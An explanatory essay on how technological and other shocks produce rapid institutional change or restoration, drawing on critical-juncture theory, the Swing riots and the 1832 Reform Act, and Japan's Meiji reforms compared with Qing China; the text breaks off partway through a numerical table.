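# When technological shocks change institutions quickly, and when the old order returns

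## What counts as rapid change and what counts as restoration

A war, epidemic, financial collapse or new machine sometimes brings new laws and new rulers within a few years. At other times the old order survives almost untouched, or falls and then comes back. The size of the shock explains less of this difference than one might expect, and the Black Death is a standard example.

*Pandemics, Places, and Populations* (Jedwab, Johnson and Koyama, 2019) estimates that the plague killed about 40% of Europe's population between 1347 and 1352. Many European peasants at the time were serfs, who owed a lord labour and could not freely leave his land. With so many workers dead, the survivors could bargain, and wages rose. Serfdom then declined in western Europe but grew stronger east of the river Elbe, in what historians call the "second serfdom". *Will AI Produce the Next Great Divergence?* (Nagar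 and Eaves, 2026) repeats the account in Acemoglu and Robinson's *Why Nations Fail* that eastern lords used their power to cap workers' pay and western lords did not.

Scholars disagree about how population loss affected serfdom. Evsey Domar argued in 1970 that it caused the second serfdom, because scarce workers were more valuable and lords had more to gain by coercing them. Robert Brenner replied in 1976 that western Europe had lost a comparable share of its people, yet coercion there fell. *Contagious Coercion*, a 2023 working paper, recounts this exchange, which leaves the effect of labour scarcity ambiguous. Peters, in *Government Finance and Imposition of Serfdom after the Black Death*, seeks an explanation for the difference in royal finances. She argues that serfdom ran against the sovereign's interests but that most nobles needed it to keep their standing. In data from the fourteenth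 to the eighteenth centuries, nobles secured serfdom where the sovereign had few other ways to pay for war.

The comparison between eastern and western Europe is rougher than short retellings suggest. According to *Labour and Forced Labour in Early Modern History (ca. 1500–1800)*, the population crash fell disproportionately on the more urbanised parts of the west, so the two regions did not suffer quite the same shock. The divergence was also slow. *Late-Medieval Agriculture*, a set of University of Toronto lecture notes, places it between about 1300 and 1520. The Black Death is good evidence that a shock alone does not determine the outcome, but it doesn't show how fast institutions can change.

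### Terms and time limits

Here, an institution is a lasting rule or organisation that determines who may decide what, such as a voting law, a regulator or a system of property. Guardiancich (2009), in *Institutional survival and return*, adds that one party designs such rules, another has to obey them and a third enforces them. Changing an institution therefore usually changes who has power over whom.

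A technological shock is a sudden change in how a technology affects a society. The technology need not be new. The shock can come when a technology arrives, when it spreads, when a rival acquires it, or when it fails. A steam warship is a shock to a country that faces one for the first time, and so is an explosion at a reactor that has run without incident for years.

Rapid institutional change means a change in who holds authority, or in binding rules, within about three years of the shock. A change still in force ten years later counts as lasting. Restoration means that the earlier rules and power-holders survive the shock or return after it, even if some names and procedures change.

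Both time limits are partly arbitrary, and the three-year limit is strict. Political scientists use the term "critical juncture" for a short period in which choices have an unusually large effect on which institutions follow, but the well-known junctures in Collier and Collier's *Critical Junctures and Historical Legacies* (1991) lasted between nine and twenty-three years. The case for a tight limit is that, as Capoccia and Kelemen argue in *The Study of Critical Junctures* (2007), the longer an upheaval lasts, the more likely old constraints are to re-emerge and influence decisions again. A reform two decades after a shock could also have many other causes.

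The ten-year limit allows some hindsight in judging whether a change has lasted. *Building Blocks and Methodological Challenges* (Collier and Munck 2017) describes a dispute over the market reforms that Latin American governments made in the 1980s and 1990s. Some specialists saw an enduring legacy in the region's party systems, while others thought it was still too early to tell. Ten years is therefore a low bar, but no rule on AI that a government has made since 2022 can meet it before 2032.

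Restoration is the hardest of these terms to apply, because an old arrangement can continue under a new name. Guardiancich studied Croatia and Hungary, whose governments overhauled their pension systems in the late 1990s by adding individual investment funds to public schemes that paid pensioners out of current contributions. He found that the old system persisted in two ways. In what he calls replication, the new scheme did the same job as its predecessor, so people's incentives hardly changed. In reaction, the reform did change incentives, and the people who lost out then demanded the old ones back. He attributes both to governments that legislated alone and spread the gains and losses unevenly. Since the old system persisted despite major changes in the law, the test of restoration has to be who decides and who benefits.

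### Critical junctures

Seymour Martin Lipset and Stein Rokkan began this line of research in 1967, when they traced western Europe's party systems to a few decisive periods in each country's past. Collier and Collier turned the idea into a sequence of steps in their study of how eight Latin American states first gave organised labour a legal place in politics.

The sequence starts with antecedent conditions, the baseline for measuring later change. In Latin America these included landowners' control over peasants and their influence in the state. The next stage is a cleavage or crisis, which here was class conflict in the cities and mines, with radical unions and, in several countries, insurrectionary strikes. The juncture itself is the rapid creation of new institutions that follows. Governments legalised unions and built systems of labour relations, some under authoritarian rule to control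 workers, others under parties that wanted workers' votes. The final stage is the legacy, the lasting pattern of ties between unions, parties and regimes.

The legacy rarely appears immediately. A government that moved left might provoke a coup, and a centrist government might later replace the generals. Collier and Collier therefore ask separately what produced the legacy and what kept it going. They also expect every legacy to end eventually.

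Collier and Munck warn against confusing a shock with a critical juncture. The attacks of 11 September 2001 were a shock, and the change in American law that followed is the possible juncture. Even a severe shock may not produce a juncture. The Great Depression did not directly contribute to the labour politics that Collier and Collier studied. Acemoglu and Robinson use "critical juncture" more loosely, to mean the disruptive event itself, and Nagar and Eaves follow them when they call AI a critical juncture. Under the stricter definition, AI is the shock, and whether a juncture follows depends on how governments and others respond.

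Capoccia and Kelemen define a critical juncture as a relatively short period in which people's decisions are much more likely to affect the outcome than before or after. The period is short compared with how long its legacy lasts. To apply the definition, one has to specify the institution, since the same period can be critical for a country's party system but unimportant for its courts.

They then propose a way to compare junctures, with two ingredients. The probability jump is the rise in the probability of the outcome, from its lowest point just before or during the juncture (P₀) to its level afterwards (P₁). Temporal leverage is the time between the end of the juncture and the outcome (T₁) divided by the length of the juncture itself (T₀). One way of combining them is

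CJ = [(P₁ − P₀) / (1 − ln P₁)] × ln(T₁ / T₀)

where a higher score means a more critical juncture. Suppose one decision, taken years ahead, raises the probability of an outcome from 0.1 to 0.6, and another, taken hours before, raises it from 0.9 to 0.95. The probability term is about 0.33 for the early decision and 0.05 for the late one, a sevenfold difference before time enters at all. Capoccia and Kelemen do not want historians to go about calculating scores. Nobody knows these probabilities. The formula is there to expose what people already assume when they argue that one moment mattered more than another.

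Their model case is Germany in January 1933. The historian Henry Ashby Turner reconstructed the thirty days before Hitler became chancellor and found that about a dozen men were really free to decide what happened, and that a military government was still a realistic alternative. That month of choices led to a regime that lasted twelve years, which gives a time term of about 5. A reform that took three years and lasted exactly ten would get 1.2, so some fairly modest junctures pass the three-year and ten-year tests.

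Capoccia and Kelemen also use the method to argue that an article of the 1958 Treaty of Rome is a better candidate for the founding moment of the European legal order than the European Court of Justice's famous rulings of 1963 and 1964. The article let national judges refer questions to the court. A low-level German customs official had suggested it, and the governments that signed the treaty did not foresee its effect. The later rulings held that European law gives individuals rights they can use in national courts, and that it overrides conflicting national law. But the court had a lasting interest in such doctrines and a steady flow of cases, so it might well have reached them later anyway, and they were not accepted everywhere until 1979.

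If critical junctures are periods of open choice, people can also choose to keep the institutions they have. Capoccia and Kelemen call an episode a near miss when large change was possible and seriously considered but did not happen. Collier and Munck, by contrast, do not count an episode as a critical juncture unless it leaves an enduring legacy. The disagreement is partly about words, but it affects method. Anyone who studies only the upheavals that succeeded cannot tell which of their features mattered, since the failures may have had the same ones. A comparison of change with restoration therefore has to include near misses.

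### Why an opening is not enough

Soifer (2009), in *What is a Critical Juncture?*, distinguishes two kinds of cause. A permissive condition loosens the usual limits on change, and a productive condition determines which change people make while those limits are loosened. He developed the distinction to explain why countries diverge, but it also helps to explain cases where no change occurs.

| | Productive condition present | Productive condition absent |
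|---|---|---|
| **Permissive condition present** | The limits loosen and someone with power installs a replacement. New institutions follow. | The limits loosen and nobody installs a replacement. This is a near miss, and the old order stands. |
| **Permissive condition absent** | A plan has backers, but they cannot get past its opponents. Little changes, or small additions grow up beside the old rules. | Ordinary continuity. |

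In the top right-hand cell, the old order survives a discredited government or a frightened public. This surprises people, but institutions continue by default. Judges go on applying a law until somebody repeals it, and officials go on signing orders until somebody replaces them. If no one does so while the limits are loose, the limits tighten again with the same rules and mostly the same people in place. For example, some American presidents have come to office as opponents of a weakened governing coalition, with every chance to build a new majority, and have failed to build it.

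Capoccia, in *Critical Junctures*, gives further reasons why favourable conditions can fail to produce change. Politicians may never mobilise the groups that want it, or they may try and narrowly lose. Bargaining can also end in an arrangement that none of the parties wanted. Capoccia emphasises the decisions of powerful people. He notes that Soifer takes no position on this, so for Soifer a productive condition may be a leader's choice or something impersonal, such as the state of the treasury.

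The Black Death fits the scheme reasonably well. Scarce labour loosened the old terms between lord and peasant on both sides of the Elbe. If Peters is right, the nobles' hold over royal finances was the productive condition in the east and led to more serfdom, which shows that an opening can benefit the people already in charge.

### Path dependence

A choice made in a few months can bind people decades later. The usual explanation is path dependence, in which each step along a path makes it harder to leave. The economist Brian Arthur illustrates this with an island where cars have just arrived and drivers may use either side of the road. Once slightly more drivers keep to one side, the others have a reason to join them, and soon everyone does. A chance event as small as a dog in the road may determine which side they settle on.

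Capoccia and Kelemen think Arthur's story is a poor picture of politics because it leaves out power. They point out that the authorities in Paris introduced an official keep-right rule in 1794, and that Napoleon's conquests carried it to much of the continent. Arthur's account of how a convention reinforces itself still holds, but political and military power established this one.

An institution can last without being path-dependent. Collier and Munck take from the sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe the idea of a constant cause, which produces the same result anew each year. For example, Latin American miners and oil workers in isolated camps were prone to strike, whatever their governments had done about unions decades earlier. An institution sustained by such a cause may persist only as long as the cause does, and its founding explains little.

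Path dependence does not make an institution permanent. An institution with a 95% chance of surviving each year has only about a 60% chance of surviving ten. In a strict version of the theory, associated with James Mahoney, a chance event sets off a chain of events with deterministic properties. Guardiancich objects that this version fits badly with institutions that people constantly fight over.

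### The case for gradual change

A rival school holds that junctures are the wrong place to look for institutional change. Streeck and Thelen (2005), in *Institutional change in advanced political economies*, criticize existing theories for either understating change or treating it as minor adjustment. Mahoney and Thelen (2010), in *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change*, open with Britain's House of Lords, a chamber of hereditary aristocrats that the early Labour Party wanted to abolish but never did, despite repeated chances. Instead, the chamber changed through a series of reforms, none of which looks like a revolution on its own. A Liberal government cut its powers in 1911, a Conservative one added members appointed for life in 1958, and a Labour one removed most of the hereditary members at the turn of the century. By 2006 the chamber had a reputation for defending civil liberties.

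Mahoney and Thelen describe four ways this happens. In layering, reformers who cannot remove a rule add new ones on top of it or beside it. Social Democrats across Europe stopped conservatives from dismantling public pensions but could not stop them from adding voluntary private ones, which conservatives hope will grow over time. In drift, the rule stays the same while circumstances change. Japan's Liberal Democrats stayed in power partly by not reassigning parliamentary seats as voters moved to the cities. In conversion, people use an existing rule for a new purpose. In displacement, a new rule replaces the old one.

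The route reformers take depends on how easily defenders can block change and how much room the rule leaves for interpretation. Where blocking is easy, Mahoney and Thelen expect layering if the rule is tight and drift if it is loose. Where blocking is hard, they expect displacement if the rule is tight and conversion if it is loose.

The juncture view is better supported in a given case if records show that decision-makers nearly chose a real alternative, if similar countries diverged after their leaders chose differently, or if the new arrangement outlived the emergency that produced it. The gradual view is better supported if the change was under way before the shock and continued at much the same pace afterwards, if the decisive rule kept its wording while its effects shifted, or if the key decision would probably have come a few years later anyway. Slow pressure can still end in a sudden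 break. Capoccia and Kelemen call this a tipping point rather than a juncture, because the outcome had been growing more likely all along and no brief period of choice decided it.

The two views are less opposed than their advocates sometimes suggest, and Collier and Munck treat the difference as one of degree. The gradual view still matters for judging cases, because a three-year test will miss a transformation that takes thirty years. A country that looks restored at year three may already be moving toward a different order.

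### Questions for each case

These theories suggest questions to ask about any shock, whether or not change followed. One is who could block change. Political scientists call a person or body whose agreement is needed a veto player, and a shock that leaves every veto player in place makes change only a little easier. Another is whether a plan was ready. Three years is a short time to invent a replacement, agree on it and pass it, so a proposal that already exists has a large advantage.

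To take effect, a plan also needs state capacity, which is a government's ability to carry out its decisions through money, staff, information and force. Enforcers can also take a law further than its authors intended. In 1964 the US Congress created a deliberately weak commission on equal employment, and officials, civil rights groups and courts built it into one of the world's strongest affirmative action regimes.

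Rulers generally have little reason to give anything up when they would lose little by refusing. In Peters's account, sovereigns disliked serfdom but accepted it where the alternative was an unpaid army.

It also matters who defended the result afterwards. Mahoney and Thelen argue that those who benefit from an institution have to keep mobilising support and win the arguments over what the rules mean, because institutions do not keep themselves going. Their example of stability is Suharto's authoritarian regime in Indonesia, which lasted because he kept assembling new coalitions behind it. But by balancing these groups against one another, he also weakened the bodies that could have used force on the regime's behalf, which helped to bring it down.

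## Threshing machines, riots and parliamentary reform in England, 1811–1834

English workers destroyed machines on a large scale twice in the early nineteenth century. Between 1811 and 1816 the Luddites, who were textile workers, broke knitting frames and other machinery in the Midlands and the north. The government sent troops, and in 1812 Parliament passed the Frame Breaking Act, which made the offence punishable by death. No political reform followed. In August 1830 farm labourers in Kent began destroying threshing machines, and within months the unrest had spread across southern and eastern England. The government put this down by force as well. Yet in June 1832 Parliament passed the Reform Act, the first change to its electoral rules in nearly two centuries.

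The 1832 Reform Act passed less than two years after the first Swing riots and was still in force ten years later, so the change was both rapid and lasting. It is less clear how much threshing machines contributed to it. The machines would need to have caused the riots, and the riots would need to have influenced voters, since the labourers themselves could not vote.

### Machines and riots

Threshing loosens grain from its husk. Labourers did it by hand through the winter, when farms had little other work, and it supplied up to half of their winter income. Andrew Meikle invented a threshing machine in 1786, but early models were expensive and unreliable, and farmers did not buy many until after 1810. A horse-powered machine made each worker about five times as productive, and a water-powered one about ten times.

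Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, tested whether threshing machines caused the riots of 1830–32, called the Swing riots after the fictitious "Captain Swing" whose name appeared on threatening letters to farmers. The riots involved more than 3,000 incidents, including arson, looting and attacks on officials. Crowds attacked 514 threshing machines in the second half of 1830 alone.

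No census of threshing machines exists, so Caprettini and Voth searched 118,758 issues of regional newspapers for advertisements that mentioned them, usually because a farm was for sale or a manufacturer was listing customers. They added machines recorded in official farming surveys and matched the results to riots in 9,674 parishes. The probability of a riot was 13.6% in parishes with no recorded machine and 26.1% in parishes with one.

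That comparison could mislead, since farmers who feared their labourers might have avoided buying machines. Caprettini and Voth therefore used heavy clay soil as an instrument, meaning something that affects riots only by affecting how many machines farmers bought. Early machines were profitable only for wheat, which was hard to grow on English clay, so parishes with more heavy soil had fewer machines. Parishes with only heavy soil had half as many machines as parishes with none, and about half as many riots. Heavy soil was unrelated to population density, spending on the poor or unrest before 1830, which makes it more credible that machines were the link.

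The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. In a simple regression, each extra machine is associated with about 0.4 more riots. Using soil as an instrument raises the estimate to about 6.5. Caprettini and Voth attribute much of the gap to poor records: crowds attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but only 36 of these had advertised one. Even so, the larger estimate cannot hold everywhere. Multiplied by the average of 0.062 recorded machines per parish, it implies about 0.4 riots per parish, more than the 0.31 that occurred. By the same calculation, the smaller estimate accounts for only 7 or 8% of the riots.

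Labourers rioted less over machines where they could find other work. In the half of parishes closer to a manufacturing centre, the link between machines and riots was a third as strong as in the other half. The link was stronger where landowners had enclosed more of the common land, on which labourers had once kept a cow or a few sheep. Both results come from simple regressions, because the soil instrument is too weak to use on half the sample. Caprettini and Voth call them suggestive. The UBS Center's *What history can teach us about AI backlash* (2026) draws on history of this kind for lessons about hostility to AI.

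Threshing machines were one of several causes of the riots. The harvest had been poor, Irish migrants were competing for work, and parish relief was under strain. In a summary by the American Economic Association, Voth compares the riots to a wildfire and says we need to explain why the forest was dry, since someone will always throw a match.

### From riots to votes

At most 3% of the English population could vote before 1832. The typical constituency was a small market town surrounded by farms, and in some constituencies a landowner or the Treasury effectively chose the MPs. Apart from London and Liverpool, the large industrial cities had no seats of their own. The Tories had governed for most of the previous quarter-century, and their leaders opposed any change. Most Whigs were also landowners or other wealthy men, but their leaders had long wanted to give votes to more property owners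 and seats to the industrial cities.

In February 1830 the House of Commons rejected a proposal to give seats to Birmingham, Leeds and Manchester. In March 1831 it approved a much broader reform bill by 302 votes to 301. Earl Grey, the Whig prime minister, knew that a majority of one would not get the bill through the House of Lords, so he asked the king for an election. The election, held between April and June, was in effect a referendum on the bill.

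Aidt and Franck (2015), in *Democratization under the Threat of Revolution*, used this election to measure how the riots affected support for reform. They compared the number of riots within 10 km of each of the 244 English constituencies with the share of its seats won by Whigs and their Radical allies. They controlled for how each constituency had voted in 1826 and for its economy, population and type of electorate. The average share of seats won by Whigs and Radicals rose from 42.9% in 1830 to 56.6% in 1831.

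They estimated the effect in three ways. In a simple regression, each nearby riot added 0.47 percentage points to the Whig share. When they matched constituencies that had more than one riot to similar places with one or none, the riots added about 14 points. Finally, because the riots had spread along the roads from Kent, they used each constituency's walking time from Sevenoaks, where they place the first riots, as an instrument for the number of riots nearby. This gave about 2.5 points per riot.

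Aidt and Franck conclude that the Whigs would not have won a majority in 1831 without the riots, but this depends on which estimate one accepts. They say the first explains about half of the Whig gain, but by their own arithmetic the riots raised the average Whig share from 42.9% to 48.1%, which is nearer two-fifths of the gain. Without that contribution, the Whigs would still have won about 51% of English seats. The matching estimate explains about three-quarters of the gain, and without that the Whigs would have fallen short of a majority. The third estimate, multiplied by the average of 9.5 riots per constituency, gives an increase of 24 percentage points, far more than the actual rise. It is also the most fragile, because places near Sevenoaks are alike in other ways. When Aidt and Franck control for latitude and longitude, walking time from Sevenoaks only weakly predicts riots, although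 the estimated effect of riots on the Whig share remains statistically significant.

The evidence that the riots had some effect is stronger. Places where riots later broke out had not swung to the Whigs in the election of 1830, which came before nearly all the violence. Riots between 50 and 75 km away had no detectable effect on the 1831 election, so voters seem to have reacted to what they saw for themselves. The result also holds when Aidt and Franck account for petitions about slavery, Catholic rights and reform, and for how harshly the courts punished rioters.

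These voters had little sympathy for the labourers. Many were tenant farmers and townspeople, and the rioters were burning farmers' haystacks. Aidt and Franck's explanation is that people who had seen the violence feared that radical politicians might turn it into a revolution. A limited reform would satisfy the middle-class dissidents who could have led one.

### Other causes of the Reform Act

The election was only one of several points at which reform could have failed. Reform first needed a government that wanted it, and a quarrel among the Tories helped to provide one. The Duke of Wellington's Tory ministry had granted Catholics political rights in 1829, and some Tories who resented this helped vote it out of office in November 1830. The riots were then at their peak, but the quarrel had begun before them. Grey's Whigs, who took office next, had supported reform for years. In the previous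 section's terms, the Whigs were the productive condition, and the Tory collapse and the fear of unrest were permissive conditions.

The Swing riots do not seem to have influenced the Commons vote of March 1831. *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?* (2019) examines how each member voted and finds that peaceful campaigning and mass support for reform were important. Some members also had a political interest in the bill, especially if their county stood to gain seats. Violence in towns had some influence, but rural violence had none. The bill passed by one vote, so almost any influence on members could have decided it. Together with Aidt and Franck's results, this suggests that the rural riots mattered by changing who sat in the Commons, and hardly at all by persuading sitting members.

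The French overthrew Charles X in July 1830, and Belgium broke away from the Netherlands later that year. The first rioters had probably not heard the news from Paris, but educated people across England knew of it by November. Aidt, Leon and colleagues report in *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* that between 1820 and 1938 a revolution somewhere in Europe was associated with a 75% rise in the odds of a voting reform in neighbouring countries. News that reached the whole country may well explain why people associated burning haystacks with revolution, but it cannot explain why constituencies close to riots moved further toward the Whigs than those farther away.

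By the time of the final crisis over the Reform Bill, the Swing riots had been over for a year. The Lords rejected the bill in the autumn of 1831, and after months of deadlock Grey resigned in May 1832. Unrest then broke out in the industrial towns of the Midlands and the north, with some support from middle-class reform groups such as the Birmingham Political Union. King William IV gave up trying to form another government under Wellington and promised to create enough new lords to pass the bill. The Tory lords gave way to avoid losing their majority. At this stage, pressure from the towns probably mattered more than events in the countryside.

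This helps to explain why the Luddites achieved so little. The government of their time did not want reform, and there was no bill for frightened voters to support. Their attacks were concentrated in textile districts, many of which had few seats or none, while the Swing riots took place around the market towns that elected much of the Commons. Aidt and Franck found that earlier riots did not raise the Whig share in any of the seven elections from 1802 to 1826. Their data for those years cover food riots and rural labour disputes, so they are only indirect evidence about frame-breaking, but they suggest that violence alone was not enough.

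Aidt and Franck think that without the riots Parliament would almost certainly have reformed itself eventually, but not in 1832.

### Why rulers share power

Giving poorer people the vote usually means higher taxes for the rich. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, argue that the rich agree to it anyway when nothing else will prevent a revolution.

In their model, a rich minority holds power over a poor majority. A revolution is hopeless in most years, but in any given year there is a probability q that the poor could carry one out. The elite can respond to this threat by taxing itself and paying the poor, or by giving them the vote. But the poor know that the elite will stop the payments as soon as the danger passes. The vote is permanent in the model, so the poor can go on setting taxes in quiet years too.

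Let y be a poor person's yearly income without any payments, and T the largest payment that taxes can fund. Let R be a poor person's yearly income after a revolution, which is whatever output survives the fighting, divided among the poor. Finally, β is a number between 0 and 1 for how much people value next year's income compared with this year's. When a threat arises, payments fail to prevent a revolution, and the elite has to extend the vote, if

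y + T × [1 − β(1 − q)] < R

The left side is the yearly value to the poor of living under an elite that pays them only when they pose a threat. If threats are rare, q is small, so the term in brackets is small and the promise of payments is worth little.

Suppose y is 20, T is 10, R is 25.5 and β is 0.9. If a threat arises in one year out of ten, elite rule with payments is worth 21.9 a year to the poor, less than the 25.5 from revolt, so they would revolt. They would accept the vote instead, because it would give them 30 every year. If a threat arises in eight years out of ten, elite rule with payments is worth 28.2, and the poor stay quiet without the vote. In this example, payments are enough to prevent revolt when threats arise in more than five years out of ten. The elite then prefers payments to extending the vote, because it can stop them in quiet years.

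The threat of revolution also has to be serious, because the elite need not concede anything if the poor would gain almost nothing from revolting. The poor have more to seize in a more unequal society, so payments are less likely to satisfy them.

A well-organised working class may therefore be less likely to win the vote, because it can keep collecting payments. Acemoglu and Robinson use this to explain why Britain and France extended the vote, while nineteenth-century Germany built a welfare state and a Prussian oligarchy kept power. Germany had the largest socialist party in Europe, and workers in Britain and France were less organised.

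Grey's statement to Parliament in 1831, "I am reforming to preserve, not to overthrow", fits the theory. But Acemoglu and Robinson themselves point out that the Reform Act fits their model poorly in one respect. The vote works as a promise only if the poor become the majority of voters, and in 1832 they did not. Aidt and Franck's version, in which the elite won over the middle class to keep it from allying with the labourers, is closer to what happened.

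The model also leaves out repression, which was the government's main response to both waves of machine-breaking. In the model, any revolution the poor attempt succeeds. The government sent an army against the Luddites and gave them neither payments nor votes.

Acemoglu and Robinson reject the rival idea that parties extend the vote to win new supporters, largely because the Conservatives lost the election that followed their own Reform Act of 1867. The idea is harder to dismiss for 1832, since the Whigs expected the new voters to favour them. Roger Congleton, whom Aidt, Leon and colleagues quote, objects more broadly to the idea that unrest leads to reform, because most countries have had large demonstrations that produced no obvious reform. Aidt and his co-authors reply in effect that a threat leads to reform only if slower changes, such as the growth of industry and cities, have already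 brought a country close to it.

### Who gained

The Act gave the vote to borough householders with property worth at least ten pounds a year and to county tenants who paid at least fifty pounds in rent. The electorate grew from 2–3% of the population to 4–6%. Industrial cities and the counties gained seats. Landowners kept a great deal of influence because 123 constituencies still had fewer than a thousand voters and voting was not secret until 1872.

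Farm labourers did not get the vote, and a special commission sentenced 252 rioters to death. The labourers' gains were local. Many farmers agreed to a minimum wage during the riots, and the machines may have been slower to return where there had been riots. Voth and Caprettini (2017) studied advertisements for threshing and mowing machines from 1832 to 1853 in a working paper also called *Rage Against the Machines*, revised in 2019. Parishes at an average distance from a riot adopted 42% more of these machines than parishes that had riots, and were home to about a third more inventors in the decade after the riots. The version published in 2020 leaves these results out, so they deserve less weight than the findings about what caused the riots.

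The new Parliament soon made farm labourers' position worse. The old Poor Law required each parish to support its residents in need. An official inquiry attributed 300 of the 410 cases of unrest it examined to low wages and unemployment, but it largely blamed the riots on the failings of poor relief. The Poor Law of 1834 set out to deny help to able-bodied people unless they entered a workhouse, where conditions were deliberately harsh. Whigs and Tories had already agreed that poor relief needed reform, so widening the electorate had not divided them on this question.

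Workers in the Chartist movement repeatedly asked for the vote in the 1830s and 1840s, but Parliament refused. In the 1850s Lord John Russell proposed extending the vote to better-off workers, but most MPs saw no need. Workers became a majority of town voters only after 1867, and farm labourers did not get the vote until 1884.

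## Steamships and state reform in Japan and China after 1850

In East Asia the pressure for reform came from foreign navies, rather than from rioters and voters as it had in England a generation earlier. Britain defeated China in the First Opium War of 1839–42, and in 1853 an American squadron under Commodore Matthew Perry sailed into Edo Bay, beside present-day Tokyo, and demanded that Japan open up or risk war. Neither country could match Western steamships and guns. Both governments signed treaties that opened ports to foreign trade, took away their control over tariffs and exempted foreigners from local courts.

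Within twenty years of Perry's arrival, Japan had a central government, a conscript army, a national land tax and a plan for compulsory schooling. China's rulers acquired modern guns and ships but did not announce reforms on this scale until 1901, and their dynasty fell eleven years later.

Japan unified after 1850 while China fragmented, although China had been the more centralized state. The Qing emperor governed China from Beijing through a single civil service, recruited by examination. In Japan the shogun, a hereditary military ruler from the Tokugawa family, directly governed only about 15% of the country. Some 260 lords, the daimyo, governed the rest, each with his own army, taxes and laws, and the emperor in Kyoto was a figurehead. In *Geopolitics and Asia's little divergence*, Koyama, Moriguchi and Sng (2018) set out to explain why the two countries changed in opposite directions.

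### Japan, 1853–1877

Perry's visit discredited the shogunate but did not bring it down. Many samurai, the hereditary warriors who by now worked mostly as officials, saw the treaties as a surrender. The most dangerous opposition came from Satsuma and Choshu, two large domains whose lords had long been outside the Tokugawa's circle of allies. Western warships bombarded both domains in 1863–64, so their leaders learned how strong the foreigners were.

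The shogunate was changing too, bringing in French officers to train troops and approving a railway from Edo to Yokohama. According to the historian William Beasley, its plans of 1866–67 for a stronger central government hastened the civil war, because Satsuma and Choshu feared losing their chance. In 1867 the last shogun, Yoshinobu, handed his powers back to the emperor, expecting to lead a council of lords at the imperial court. *Making reform and stability compatible with each other* (Yamada 2021) recounts that other major lords supported this plan. Activists from Satsuma and Choshu stopped it with a coup in January 1868 and then won the civil war that followed.

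The victors presented the change as a return to imperial rule, and historians call it the Meiji Restoration, after the new emperor. Their slogan had been "revere the emperor, expel the barbarians", but once in office they dropped the call to expel foreigners. The imperial family had held little power since the twelfth century, and the men who now made the decisions were mostly samurai of modest rank. By the test of who decides and who benefits, the change therefore did not restore an earlier order.

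Japan's new leaders still found the old ceremonial form useful. Haym and Motin (2025), in *Best Practices and Elite Belief*, describe a ceremony in April 1868 at which the emperor promised, among other things, to seek knowledge throughout the world. The ceremony, which the new leaders staged with great care, bound quarrelsome lords and court nobles to the emperor's will, and so to the few men who advised him.

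Reform then moved quickly. In 1869 the lords surrendered their land and people to the emperor and became his officials, and in 1871 the government abolished the domains and sent out governors. Because it expected a fight, it had first put the armies of three domains under the court's command, but the lords gave way peacefully. More than three-quarters of the domains owed more than a year's revenue, and about a fifth owed more than three years'. The lords escaped these debts and received pensions and noble titles. The government announced compulsory schooling in 1872, and conscription and a uniform land tax in 1873.

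The general population was less cooperative. Peasants rose against the land tax, the schools and conscription in 1873–74, and some uprisings that decade drew as many as 100,000 farmers. In a few prefectures, people believed that officials were drawing blood and sending it to foreigners through the telegraph wires. The government crushed the revolts and often executed their leaders, but it also made concessions, cutting the tax from 3% of land value to 2.5% in 1877 and compulsory schooling from eight years to three in 1880.

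The samurai had more to lose. About 400,000 households received hereditary stipends, which made up more than 30% of state spending until the government replaced them with bonds in 1876. Four major revolts followed within a year. In the last, the Satsuma Rebellion of 1877, one of the leaders of the 1868 Restoration led more than 30,000 former samurai against the new army and lost. Yamada argues that most samurai stayed out because the government had given the ablest of them work. Around 30% of former samurai found jobs in the new state, where they at first held nearly 80% of the posts.

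### China, 1839–1912

The Qing fought several wars at once. The Taiping Rebellion, a peasant uprising across southern China, lasted from 1850 to 1864, and Britain and France attacked in the middle of it. In 1858 the court ceded 600,000 square kilometres to Russia to avoid fighting on a second front. To defeat the rebels, it let provincial officials raise their own armies and pay for them with a new tax on goods in transit.

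Some of the same officials led the Self-Strengthening Movement of 1861–95. They built arsenals, shipyards and steel mills, opened mines and naval academies, and founded steamship and telegraph companies. They left landholding, general schooling and the civil service examinations largely alone. Even so, conservatives called them traitors. In 1877 the authorities tore down China's first working railway, a 14.5 km line at Wusong, amid local unrest. Opponents feared that railways and telegraphs would lead to land grabs and put porters out of work. Empress Dowager Cixi, the dominant figure at court, did not allow railway development until 1889.

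Defeat by Japan in 1894–95 discredited this approach. In 1898 the Guangxu Emperor announced sweeping reforms on the Japanese model, but conservatives ended them with a coup that September. Reform had come close to succeeding, since the emperor himself wanted it and had a plan. Two years later foreign armies occupied Beijing after the Boxer Rebellion, an anti-foreign uprising, and in January 1901 Cixi called for reform herself. The court reorganised the army, abolished the civil service examinations in 1905, promised a constitution and created provincial assemblies. When soldiers mutinied at Wuchang in 1911, these assemblies declared independence, and the dynasty fell within months.

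### A model of threat and distance

Koyama and colleagues explain the divergence by the size of the two countries and the number of fronts they had to defend. In their model, a country is a line of length L, with taxpayers spread evenly along it. An invader who arrives at one end does damage D there, and the damage shrinks by α for every unit inland. The government chooses a base and builds state capacity M there, which here mostly means military strength. That strength falls by β for every unit of distance from the base. The government stops the invader at any point where its strength at least equals the remaining damage. It can leave a strip of length up to δ exposed at the border, but if the strip is longer, the people in it revolt and the government falls.

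Capacity costs m₀ + θM² a year. Every government pays the fixed part, m₀. The rest rises with the square of the government's strength, M, so one that needs to be twice as strong pays four times as much for this part.

With one serious threat, a single government puts its base near that border and taxes the whole country to pay for it. Koyama and colleagues use this to explain why China's capital and much of its administration were in the north, close to the steppe nomads who had been its main enemy. With serious threats at both ends, D₁ and D₂, a single government has to sit somewhere in the middle and be strong enough to reach both borders:

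M = (D₁ + D₂)/2 + βL/2 − (α + β)δ

If two governments divide the country, each can put its base near its own border, and each needs only

M = D − αδ

Only the first formula includes the country's length. In a short country, a single government can draw on everyone's taxes, and extending its reach costs less than paying a second set of fixed costs. Extending it across a long country is prohibitively expensive.

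Koyama and colleagues illustrate this with a "Japan" of length 2, for the regions around Edo and Osaka, and a "China" of length 18, for its eighteen provinces. Each unit of length yields 10 in tax, and the other values are m₀ = 10, θ = 0.1, α = 4, β = 8 and δ = 0.4. "China" starts with a threat of 20 from the steppe and "Japan" with none. The table shows what their formulas give for a new threat of 5 at both ends of "Japan" and at the sea end of "China".

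**Numerical illustration (invented units)**

| | Tax revenue | Cost with one government | Cost with two governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Japan" before the new threat | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| "Japan" after it | 20 | 16.7 | 22.3 |
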